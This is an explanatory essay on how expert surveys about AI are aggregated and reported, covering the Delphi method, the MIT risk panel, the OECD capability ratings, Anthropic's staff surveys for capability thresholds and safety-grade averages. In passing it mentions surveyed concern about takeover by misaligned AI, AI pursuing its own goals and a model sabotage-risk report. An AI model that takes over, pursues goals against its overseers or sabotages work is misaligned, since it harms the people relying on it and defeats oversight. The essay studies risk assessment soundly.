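If the Summit survey's 59 respondents were a random sample from a large group of similar people, each would have an even chance of answering below the group's true median. The number who did would then behave like the number of heads in 59 coin tosses, which averages 29.5 with a standard deviation of half the square root of 59, or about 3.8. That number falls between 22 and 37 about 95% of the time, and when it does, the true median lies between the 22nd and 38th answers, ranked from lowest to highest. This gives a 95% interval for the median without assuming anything about how the answers are distributed.

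The interquartile range runs from about the 15th answer to the 45th, so it is much wider than the interval for the median. Surveying more people makes the median more precise but doesn't make them agree. With the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's 2023 extinction question, the interval for the median would run only from the 625th answer to the 697th, while the interquartile range would still cover the middle half of the answers.

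Readers can estimate the interval for the Summit's AGI question. Of the 59 respondents, 13 gave a 50% date of 2030 or earlier and 43 gave one of 2035 or earlier. The interval's endpoints, the 22nd and 38th answers, must therefore both lie between 2031 and 2035, so sampling error could move the median of 2033 by two years at most. This calculation doesn't account for bias in who was invited and who agreed to share their answers.

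### Five years or 168?

The middle half of Summit respondents' 50% dates for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. A commenter on the write-up objected that the survey underestimated the variance in timelines, citing two forecasters from the AI Futures Project. For artificial superintelligence, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Another commenter replied that the distribution of one person's beliefs is a different kind of distribution from that of many people's medians, and the first agreed.

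The reply was right, because fifty-nine people as unsure as Kokotajlo would produce the Summit's five-year range if their median dates fell close together. The comparison also set an 80% range for superintelligence against a 50% range for AGI.

But the first commenter had noticed something that could mislead readers, because "2031 to 2036" looks like a confident forecast. The survey's only clue to how confident the respondents were is that forty-eight of them also gave a year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and the median was 2030. Suppose a respondent gives a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, four and seven years after the survey. If her beliefs follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, she gives a 75% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance by 2046. Another curve through the same two points could reach 90% in 2195. The organisers didn't ask for any date beyond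 the 50% mark, so the survey doesn't show whether its respondents are as unsure as Kokotajlo.

The first commenter then made a better comparison, setting the Summit respondents' medians against those of ESPAI's 2023 respondents. Half of the ESPAI respondents' 50% dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, a far wider range than the Summit's. A third commenter attributed the difference to the definitions, since the Summit's question covered more than 90% of jobs and ESPAI's covered all tasks or occupations. The first thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different people. Both could be partly right, and an organiser could find out by giving both definitions to the same respondents.

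Adamczewski recommends a chart for ESPAI that makes this kind of confusion less likely. It shades a band around the combined curve that contains the middle half of respondents' individual curves. The width of the band at the 50% level shows how much respondents' median dates differ, and the steepness of a median curve gives a rough idea of how sure a typical respondent is. ESPAI's earlier charts showed a random selection of individual curves, which conveys that respondents disagree but doesn't quantify the disagreement.

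### What the middle half leaves out

An interquartile range can hide a split into two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people whom the organisers brought together because they disagreed. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%. Suppose the two camps were equal in size and everyone gave their camp's figure. The median would be about 10%, a figure nobody gave. The interquartile range would be 0.12% to 20%, the same as for a panel with a quarter of its answers below 0.12%, a quarter above 20% and the rest scattered in between.

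An interquartile range can also hide a minority completely. In the Summit survey, nine of the 59 respondents put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 70% or more, but the interquartile range would be the same if all nine had said 51%. The published range of 5% to 95% shows that at least one respondent was close to certain, but not that about one in seven answered 70% or more. LEAP's charts include the 10th and 90th percentiles of the experts' central forecasts, which would show a minority of that size.

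Some of the spread may come from respondents reading the question differently. One Summit respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. These two could expect much the same future yet give very different percentages. In LEAP's third wave, forecasters interpreted a question about AI in school classrooms in opposite ways, so the organisers left that question out of the analysis.

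Individual changes over time can also cancel out in the average. LEAP's organisers asked in 2025, and again nine months later, where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. But 15% of the participants who answered twice raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

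The Summit survey has the clearest example of groups with opposing views. Respondents rated whether people who work on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall mean was −0.14, which could be mistaken for general satisfaction with the current level.

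This disagreement is sensible, since someone who expects AGI in four years has more reason to worry about misaligned systems now. A critic of the survey guessed that the question added to the confusion, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. That would lower some ratings and raise others, but wouldn't obviously divide people by when they expected AGI. The organisers could find this division only because they had each person's date paired with their rating.

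## Showing the panel its own median: Delphi and related methods

In Delphi studies and similar surveys, respondents see a summary of the panel's answers and may revise their own. The panel's first median therefore influences its last one, and the final answers are no longer independent of each other. Whether revision improves the answers depends on what respondents see and which respondents change their minds.

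### Where the Delphi method came from

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the method in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). At the RAND Corporation, they had asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires without meeting as a group. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360. The experiment showed that the method could bring experts' estimates closer together, but nobody ever learned the right number, so it couldn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

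Dalkey and Helmer kept the experts apart because people in face-to-face discussions tend to take a position too early and then defend it, dismiss unfamiliar ideas, or give in to whoever argues most persuasively. Questionnaires let the organiser control what each expert learns from the others.

Most Delphi studies now follow these steps:

1. Each expert answers alone, usually with reasons.
2. The organiser summarises the answers and reasons without names.
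3. The experts read the summary, then keep or revise their answers.
4. The organiser repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing.
5. The organiser publishes the final answers.

Saeri and colleagues, who ran the MIT Delphi study, expect two benefits from this. Experts can learn from each other's arguments with less pressure to conform or to defer to high-status colleagues. They can also discover that they disagreed only because they read a definition differently.

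### The IDEA protocol

A related method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert first makes her own estimates, and the group discusses them. Each expert may then revise her estimates, and the organiser combines them.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the protocol to estimate how much AI systems add to risks such as cybercrime. They break an attack into steps and ask experts about each one. For example, they ask how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if it has full access to an AI system and a certain coding task is the hardest that the system can reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve of the attackers' chance of success against the system's ability.

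The experts give four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An expert might answer 20%, 60%, 35% and 80%. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider how low and how high the value could be. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasons during the discussion.

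They combine the answers with a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses her estimates for every step of the attack. This avoids the error of multiplying medians that come from different experts.

This takes a lot of time. One model can have dozens of quantities, most of which need estimates at five levels of ability, in two rounds. Murray and colleagues report that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the risk in question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the obstacles to such models.

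Murray and colleagues also ran a small test of whether an expert will accept any number he is shown. They asked a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one person, and his job was to look for mistakes. A panellist who sees the median of thirty colleagues' estimates has more reason to trust it over her own.

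To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues have tried having a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. The model analyses each task and gives an estimate for each specialist, and the researchers average the five. This version has no discussion stage. Because one model plays all five specialists, they probably share many of its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

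### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues held their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. They found experts through their own database, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

The team could count invitations only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of 826 invitations (20%) led to completed surveys. If all 163 are among the panel's 272 members, about 40% of the panel came through channels with no known response rate. Only nine of the panellists who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

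Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This is sensible, since a specialist in discrimination may know little about bioweapons. But people may specialise in a risk because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this could raise the estimates.

The experts judged each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify those efforts, so each expert had to imagine her own set of policies. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity.

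| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

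With business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility on governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. When everyone on the panel could pick up to three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but twentieth by severity, perhaps because the whole panel voted and only specialists rated severity.

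The percentages in the table are means. Saeri and colleagues say the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, so the medians could be much lower.

"Catastrophic" also covers financial losses of at least $100 billion, as well as a million deaths. Some experts commenting on fraud and cyberattacks treat $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, which is presumably $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, ordinary cybercrime could qualify without any single disaster. Another expert pointed out that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each would qualify too, even in a future that was good overall. So the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not an estimate of the chance of mass death alone.

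The exchange between rounds exposed problems like these, but it couldn't fix them while the severity scale stayed the same. One expert asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range the scale omits. Saeri and colleagues created this gap when they raised the threshold for catastrophe after pilot testing, and they acknowledge it as a limitation.

The researchers are careful to call the results a summary of belief, not a measure of real-world frequency. But a heading on MIT's web page about the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, without saying whose opinion this is. The page also attributes three policy implications to the experts, including the need for enforceable rules. Some panellists called for regulation in their comments, but the survey had no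 question about which measures to adopt.

### How far the experts moved

The paper's main text gives the final ratings but no figures for how far they moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from it how much the exchange changed the results.

In the published comments, one expert raised their rating of governance bodies' responsibility for AI that performs unequally across groups "after further reflection". Another moved away from the panel, raising several vulnerability ratings because colleagues seemed to be underestimating the danger of overreliance. Others kept their ratings, including one who still rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes they try. These experts evidently read the feedback and thought about it. But Saeri and colleagues picked the excerpts to be clear, concrete and varied, so we can't tell from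 them how common each reaction was.

Pre-filling the answers in later rounds spared participants a lot of typing, but it also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. An unchanged answer could therefore come from conviction or from a wish to finish quickly.

Dropouts can also make a panel look as if it has converged. If the experts with unusual views leave, the spread shrinks even if nobody has changed their mind. In the MIT study, only 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. This may not have affected the results much, because the reported numbers of raters match the numbers of specialists among all 272 experts, which suggests that Saeri and colleagues kept the last answers of those who left.

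For vulnerability and responsibility, the paper reports where the panel reached "consensus", but it defines the term inconsistently. All three definitions require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% of ratings to equal the median, while the supplement requires more than 50%. The notes to a supplementary chart include no such condition.

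The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because nobody can answer 6. Suppose experts disagree equally about two ratings. Their underlying views on each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert picks the nearest available number. If one curve is centred on 3, only 38% pick 3 and 87% pick 2, 3 or 4, so there is no consensus. If the other is centred on 5.5, 84% pick 5 and 98% pick 4 or 5, which counts as consensus by any of the definitions.

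### Agreement without accuracy

Testing whether convergence improves judgement requires questions with known answers. For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich such questions about Swiss geography and crime statistics, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw their group's average, and some saw every estimate in the group.

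When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their groups didn't become more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range or outside it, so an outsider who relied on that range would have been misled.

In a small example, five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 and answer 60, 95, 120, 180 and 345. The organiser tells them that their mean is 160.

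| Who moves halfway to 160 | New answers | New mean | Gap between lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 60, 95, 120, 180, 345 | 160 | 285 |
| Everybody | 110, 127.5, 140, 170, 252.5 | 160 | 142.5 |
| Everybody except the two most accurate | 110, 95, 120, 170, 252.5 | 149.5 | 157.5 |
| Everybody except the least accurate | 110, 127.5, 140, 170, 345 | 178.5 | 235 |

The answers get closer together whenever panelists revise toward the median, but the mean can improve, get worse or stay the same. It improves if the panelists who keep their original answers tend to be right.

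In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola placed online participants in networks where each person saw the average estimate of her neighbours. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average became more accurate, because participants with better estimates revised them less. When one central person had far more influence than the rest, the group moved towards her estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

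The two experiments don't contradict each other as much as their titles suggest. Social influence helps if the more confident people are also more accurate and nobody dominates. People who estimate a quantity they can picture may have a fair idea of how good their guess is. We have little reason to expect this of someone estimating the chance of human extinction, because she has never found out how such an estimate turned out. An expert who sticks to 0.1% or 90% may know something the others don't, or may be stubborn.

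Convergence does help the individual members, even when it does nothing for the group. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of the estimates

In the example, the members' average squared error is 13,690 before anyone moves, with 3,600 from the squared error of the mean and 10,090 from the variance. If everybody moves halfway to the mean, the variance falls to a quarter and the members' average squared error falls to about 6,120, but the squared error of the mean is still 3,600. The exchange therefore helps a policymaker who plans to consult one member of the panel, but not one who reads only the published mean.

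If people see only the median and all move part of the way towards it, even by different amounts, the spread narrows but the median stays the same. Nobody has crossed it, so as many answers are above it as before. A second round can change the published median only if some people do more than move closer to it, and the median alone gives them no new argument to consider.

### Months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged many arguments in teams, which eventually mixed the two groups. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

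According to the tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the two groups were still far apart at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that figure comes only from the tournament's experts. They also cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below their own panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The gap exaggerates the disagreement because the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while their panel could count a financial loss as one.

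The tournament is evidence against the idea that experts and superforecasters disagree about AI only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. It doesn't show which group is right. The experts may know more about AI, or people who choose to study AI risk may be more worried to begin with. The superforecasters have better records, but those records come from questions that resolved within a few years.

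Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might settle disagreements that a Delphi study can't. The earlier adversarial collaboration, with 22 participants, makes this look optimistic, since its two camps were at 20% and 0.12%. Still, readers learn more from a disagreement that persists after months of argument than from one that nobody has tried to resolve, if the organisers publish the two medians separately. A Delphi study that brought everyone to 1% would look more successful but might be less informative.

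### Numbers, reasons and names

Experts who share their reasons can reach estimates that they wouldn't reach by sharing only their numbers. In the earlier example, two experts each made a separate discovery that raised their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 10%. If they see only each other's numbers, they will find that they agree and stay at 10%. If they explain their discoveries, both should go up to 55%, which is outside the range of their original answers.

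If the spread in a Delphi study narrows around an unchanged median, panelists may only have moved their answers towards the middle. A shift in the median is a better sign that the panel learned something, although a persuasive but mistaken argument could also cause one. Readers need the figures from every round to see whether the median shifted or only the spread narrowed.

Giving panellists reasons also has problems, because someone has to select or summarise them. In the MIT study's sample feedback on AI that pursues its own goals, an AI-generated summary comes before twelve comments. The summary starts with the views of concerned experts and puts those of experts who doubt that AI has goals near the end. Saeri and colleagues reviewed all AI-generated material, and panellists could read the comments. But the average expert had about eight risks to rate, each with its own set of comments.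 Some may have read only the summaries, whose order and emphasis could then have influenced their ratings.

An organiser could measure the effect of sharing reasons by randomly assigning some panellists to see only the median, others only the reasons, and others both. Some questions would need to resolve within a year so that the organiser could compare accuracy as well as agreement.

Attaching experts' names to their reasons helps readers judge claims that depend on experience, such as a report of what attackers are doing now. It also brings back the deference that Dalkey and Helmer wanted to avoid, along with pressure from employers and peers. In the IDEA protocol, experts discuss their estimates as a group and will often learn who holds which view, so they lose some of Delphi's protection but can question each other directly.

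Some of the MIT panellists chose to mention their background in their anonymous comments. One wrote from "deployer-side experience", and another recalled an AI startup's trouble getting computing power. Other panellists can give such comments more weight, but they can't check the claims, and a detailed enough description may reveal the writer.

Removing every identifier also makes it hard to tell how many people hold a view. In the supplement to the MIT paper, the same comment about criminals' use of AI tools appears word for word under three risks. A reader who doesn't notice the repetition could count one expert as three. Putting each expert's code number beside their comments would prevent this without naming anyone, although colleagues might guess the author of a whole set of comments more easily than the author of one.

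## Small panels that rate present AI systems

Some organisers ask experts to rate what AI can do now. These panels often have only five to twenty members, so one answer can decide the result. That result may directly inform a decision, such as which safeguards a company applies to a new model. Because the systems already exist, other people can test them to see whether the panel was right.

### Eleven experts and a numeracy test

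The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has asked computer scientists whether AI could pass tests written for people. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (OECD, 2023) describes studies that used the OECD's own tests of literacy and numeracy for adults and of science for 15-year-olds.

In a 2016 pilot, eleven experts met for two days and rated AI on each question with Yes, Maybe or No. Some used Maybe when they were uncertain, and others used it for a hesitant Yes. In 2021 the OECD therefore asked eleven experts how confident they were that AI could carry out each task, and offered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and "Don't know". The experts had two weeks to answer online, then saw the group's results and discussed them for several hours in an online meeting.

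To reach a group verdict, the OECD counted ratings of 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and left out answers of 50% and "Don't know". It judged that AI could solve a question if most of the remaining votes were Yes. It dropped questions without a majority, and AI's score was the share of the other questions that it was judged able to solve. The OECD used the 50% and "Don't know" answers to see where the panel was unsure. In most of its assessments, these answers made up at least a fifth of the ratings on 39% to 54% of the questions.

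AI's literacy score rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021, which fits the progress of language models in those years. Its numeracy score fell, by 35 points on the hardest questions, although AI is not believed to have become worse at arithmetic. Five of the eleven experts had rated AI negatively on almost every question and four had rated it mostly positively, so one vote often decided the outcome, and the OECD itself calls the conclusions arbitrary.

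In an extreme case, the majority rule lets one expert move AI's score from 0% to 100%. If five experts answer 0% on all 56 numeracy questions, four answer 100% and two answer 50%, AI scores 0%. If one of the five switches to 100% on every question, AI scores 100%, although the panel's average confidence rises only from 45% to 55%. The OECD used averages for the science test, but an average confidence of 55% is harder to compare with a pupil's score.

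The two camps on numeracy had largely answered different questions. Some experts imagined a separate system for each type of problem, while others imagined one system that could handle the whole test and similar tasks outside it. The OECD clarified the scope and asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate the questions again. They understood the scope in the same way but still gave different ratings. This was because the most positive specialist counted what a year of engineering could achieve, while the most negative counted only what already existed, though he agreed that AI would probably reach the required level within the year.

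Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods in the same volume, report that experts across its studies agreed in discussion but not in their ratings. The organisers invited the experts to revise their ratings after the meeting, but none did, so the published ratings still reflected misunderstandings that the meeting had cleared up.

The OECD also tried a larger panel. It asked about 190 people to rate AI on 20 science questions, and 33 did, 15 of them graduate students. Their average confidence was 5 to 11 points lower than that of twelve regular panellists, depending on the difficulty of the questions. The OECD considered the results close enough to go back to small groups.

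The recruitment drive also tested whether public credit attracts experts. More than half of the experienced researchers who were offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. Baret and colleagues say that people in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. Withholding their names wouldn't help, because the information they hold is itself confidential.

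Researchers later gave 16 of the science questions to GPT-3.5, a model released before the survey, and it solved 12. If an average confidence above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right about 13 of the 16. Someone who had said yes to everything would have been right about 12. (The experts were rating what a team could build with current techniques, so a question that GPT-3.5 failed doesn't prove them wrong.)

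The project has since relied more on direct tests of AI systems, which experts select and interpret. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the OECD (2025) rates AI on nine five-level scales, based on a technical report that 32 experts wrote and another 25 reviewed. The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they don't cover later models. It still plans to run formal expert surveys, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*.

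### Anthropic asks its staff

The AI company Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model that describes the tests behind the decision to release it. The company's safety policy requires additional safeguards for a model that can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. By late 2025, Anthropic's models were doing so well on the automated tests that the tests alone could no longer show that a model was below this threshold, and the company began to rely on its staff's opinions.

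| Model and date of card | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Claimed productivity gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | None said yes, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Five said yes at first, none after follow-up | Median 100%, mean 152%, range 30% to 700% |
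| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One said it already could | About 300% (four times the output) |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 participants, recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool most. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would count as evidence that the model had not crossed the capability threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below 3×. Up to eight participants could therefore have said yes to complete automation without changing the result, as long as the median boost was below 3×.

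The choice of the median also mattered. The median gain of 100% means twice the output, which is well below the 3× limit. The mean gain of 220% means 3.2 times the output, which would have exceeded the limit if "3×" means three times the output. Anthropic also considered benchmark results and qualitative impressions of the model in reaching its conclusion.

The survey carried more weight for Opus 4.6, as Anthropic writes that its determination "rests primarily" on it. This time the company set no rule in advance. It asked 16 participants whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could do an entry-level researcher's job after three months of work on its tooling and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

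Anthropic then contacted all five who had given the higher answers. Several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported in the card's summary that 0 of 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement, but it also published the original split.

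The question was only whether the probability was above 50%, so "0 of 16" doesn't show how unlikely the participants thought the replacement was. If every participant had put it at 40%, the count would have been the same. The sample is also small. If the 16 had been drawn at random from the technical staff, and 17% of all the staff thought the replacement more likely than not, the sample would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

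Anthropic didn't treat the result as conclusive. It said the case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model. It also prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk, which is much of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, so a wrong verdict would do less harm.

Anthropic again included a section on its internal survey in the April 2026 model card for Mythos Preview, this time with a less clear-cut result. One of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, as quoted in the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

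The fourfold productivity figure for the same model drew more attention. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the number means and whether it is the company's own view or just what its staff said. On one reading, Anthropic would be as happy with the model as if its technical staff worked four times as many hours without getting tired.

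One commenter on the same post objected that the average speed-up of individual employees doesn't determine the overall speed-up of the work. Another agreed but doubted that this was the main reason for the gap. The effect can be large, though. If two employees work on a project one after the other, each for half the time, and the first becomes seven times as fast while the second doesn't speed up at all, their average speed-up is 4×, but the project gets done only 1.75 times as fast.

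The choice of respondents also affects these figures. In a separate survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found a self-reported productivity gain of 50%, half the median among the heavy users who tested Opus 4.5. The two surveys asked about different models, so the sample may not explain the whole difference.

### When the employer holds the answers

Anthropic could question the five because it knew who had written what, so its survey was at best confidential, not anonymous. Anthropic was also their employer, so withholding their names from the public did not protect them from pressure from their employer, which is the kind that staff at AI companies are most likely to feel.

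It isn't obvious which answer the employer would prefer. A yes could bring stricter obligations, but it would also reflect well on the product. An employee who gets a message asking her to clarify her yes may still conclude that answering no would have been less trouble.

The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic describes no such conversation with the eleven who said "unlikely", some of whom may have imagined a harder threshold than the one in the policy. Checking only the yes answers can reduce their number but not increase it. Anthropic could have contacted everyone, or the five and a few of the eleven chosen at random.

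An employer's survey has two advantages. Only staff can try an unreleased model on the company's own research, and only an organiser who knows who the respondents are can ask them what they meant. An outside body could run the survey, ask the follow-up questions and give the employer only the totals and the reasons. That would keep the second advantage without giving the employer the names.

Outside testers can also check the staff's verdict by other means. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. METR's researchers don't depend on Anthropic for their salaries, but they lack the staff's daily experience of using the models on Anthropic's projects.

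### Grades and calculations built on averages

Public ratings of AI companies can hide disagreement in the same way. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has a panel of named reviewers grade companies' safety efforts for its AI Safety Index, and it averages the grades. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, an average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F. Readers can't tell which unless they see the individual grades. If those aren't published, the reviewers also lend their reputations to an average that some of them may think is badly wrong.

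In other cases the average is only an input to a model, and few readers see it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses expert ratings to assess the evidence that an AI system is conscious. Experts give the probability that the system has each of 206 indicators, such as maintaining representations of itself. Sixteen experts rated the large language models of 2024, but only six answered every question. Two experts rated chickens, and the researchers supplied the answers for humans.

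Shiller and colleagues take the mean of the experts' probabilities for each indicator. Each run of the model draws at random which indicators are present, using these means as the probabilities. The model then updates a starting probability of one in six that the system is conscious, separately under 13 views of what consciousness is. The average across the views is 8% for the language models. Weighting the views by 13 other expert ratings of their plausibility hardly changes this result, although those ratings varied a lot.

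The researchers warn against reading this as an 8% chance that the models are conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the starting probability. They are more confident in the direction of the change and in the ranking of systems, which runs from humans down through chickens and language models to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot.

They could also have run the model separately for each expert who answered everything, but they leave the variation between experts to future work. A simplified example with two experts and ten indicators shows why this variation could matter. One expert gives every indicator a 90% chance of being present, and the other gives every indicator 10%. Each indicator that is present doubles the odds of consciousness, and each one that is absent halves them. From a starting probability of one in six, the first expert's answers lead to about 96% and the second's to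 less than 1%, for an average of 48%. Averaging their answers first gives every indicator a 50% chance of being present and leads to a result of about 28%.

The first expert thinks nearly all the indicators are present and the second thinks nearly all are absent, but the 28% comes from averaged answers that make an even mixture most likely, which neither expert believes. The real model is more complicated, so the effect of averaging could differ in size and direction. Running that model on the six complete surveys would show whether the 8% reflects six similar opinions or a compromise between very different ones.

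### One yes among sixteen

Averaging experts' answers or taking the majority makes sense if every expert has a rough idea of the same quantity. It makes less sense for judging whether a model can do something at all, because one expert who has seen the model do it knows more about this than fifteen who haven't.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show how such a gap in knowledge can arise. In one task, the model made low-level code run 427 times as fast with an experimental scaffold, more than twice the speed-up it achieved with the standard one. Someone who had worked with the experimental scaffold might well have rated the model higher than her colleagues did, and with good reason, but the median of the 16 answers would not have reflected her rating.

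More than a dozen biology experts probed Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that they "generally agreed" that the model sped up research but didn't reliably produce new insights. If one virologist in the group had found a way to get dangerous help from it, that finding would matter more than the others' general agreement.

However, a single yes in a small panel may come from someone who misread the question. According to Anthropic, all five of the higher answers for Opus 4.6 came from people who had misunderstood the threshold or hadn't thought enough about it. The OECD's numeracy panel split for a similar reason. An organiser who treated every outlier as a warning would raise alarms very often.

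How much a lone yes should count depends mainly on how often experts say yes when the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose a panel has 16 experts and, before anyone answers, there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed it. If it has, each expert independently has a 10% chance of saying yes, because few have seen the relevant evidence.

| Chance that an expert says yes by mistake | Chance of a crossing if nobody says yes | Chance of a crossing if one expert says yes |
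| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 70% |

In the top row, experts say yes as often when the model hasn't crossed the threshold as when it has, so their answers give no information about whether it has. In the bottom row, one yes and fifteen noes make a crossing more likely than not. The majority verdict is "no" in every case.

A follow-up conversation can move a panel from the top of this table towards the bottom by removing mistaken answers, which is a good argument for Anthropic's follow-up with its five respondents. But this works only if the interviewer is willing to accept a yes, and if a yes that the respondent maintains is then given more weight than one vote in sixteen.

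The wording of the threshold also matters. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace entry-level researchers would get many yes answers across most or all of its research areas. Someone whose own work is unusually easy to automate can be right that a model could do her job but wrong to conclude that it meets the threshold. For this reason, Anthropic stopped recruiting mainly heavy users after Opus 4.5, though it acknowledges that people who have barely used a model can't judge it well. For help with a biological weapon, by contrast, one route that works is enough to meet the threshold.

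An organiser can decide before the survey how to follow up if only one respondent answers yes. The obvious choice is a demonstration. Anthropic could give that respondent the tooling she thinks the model needs and a few weeks of an entry-level researcher's assignments, then count how many the model completes.

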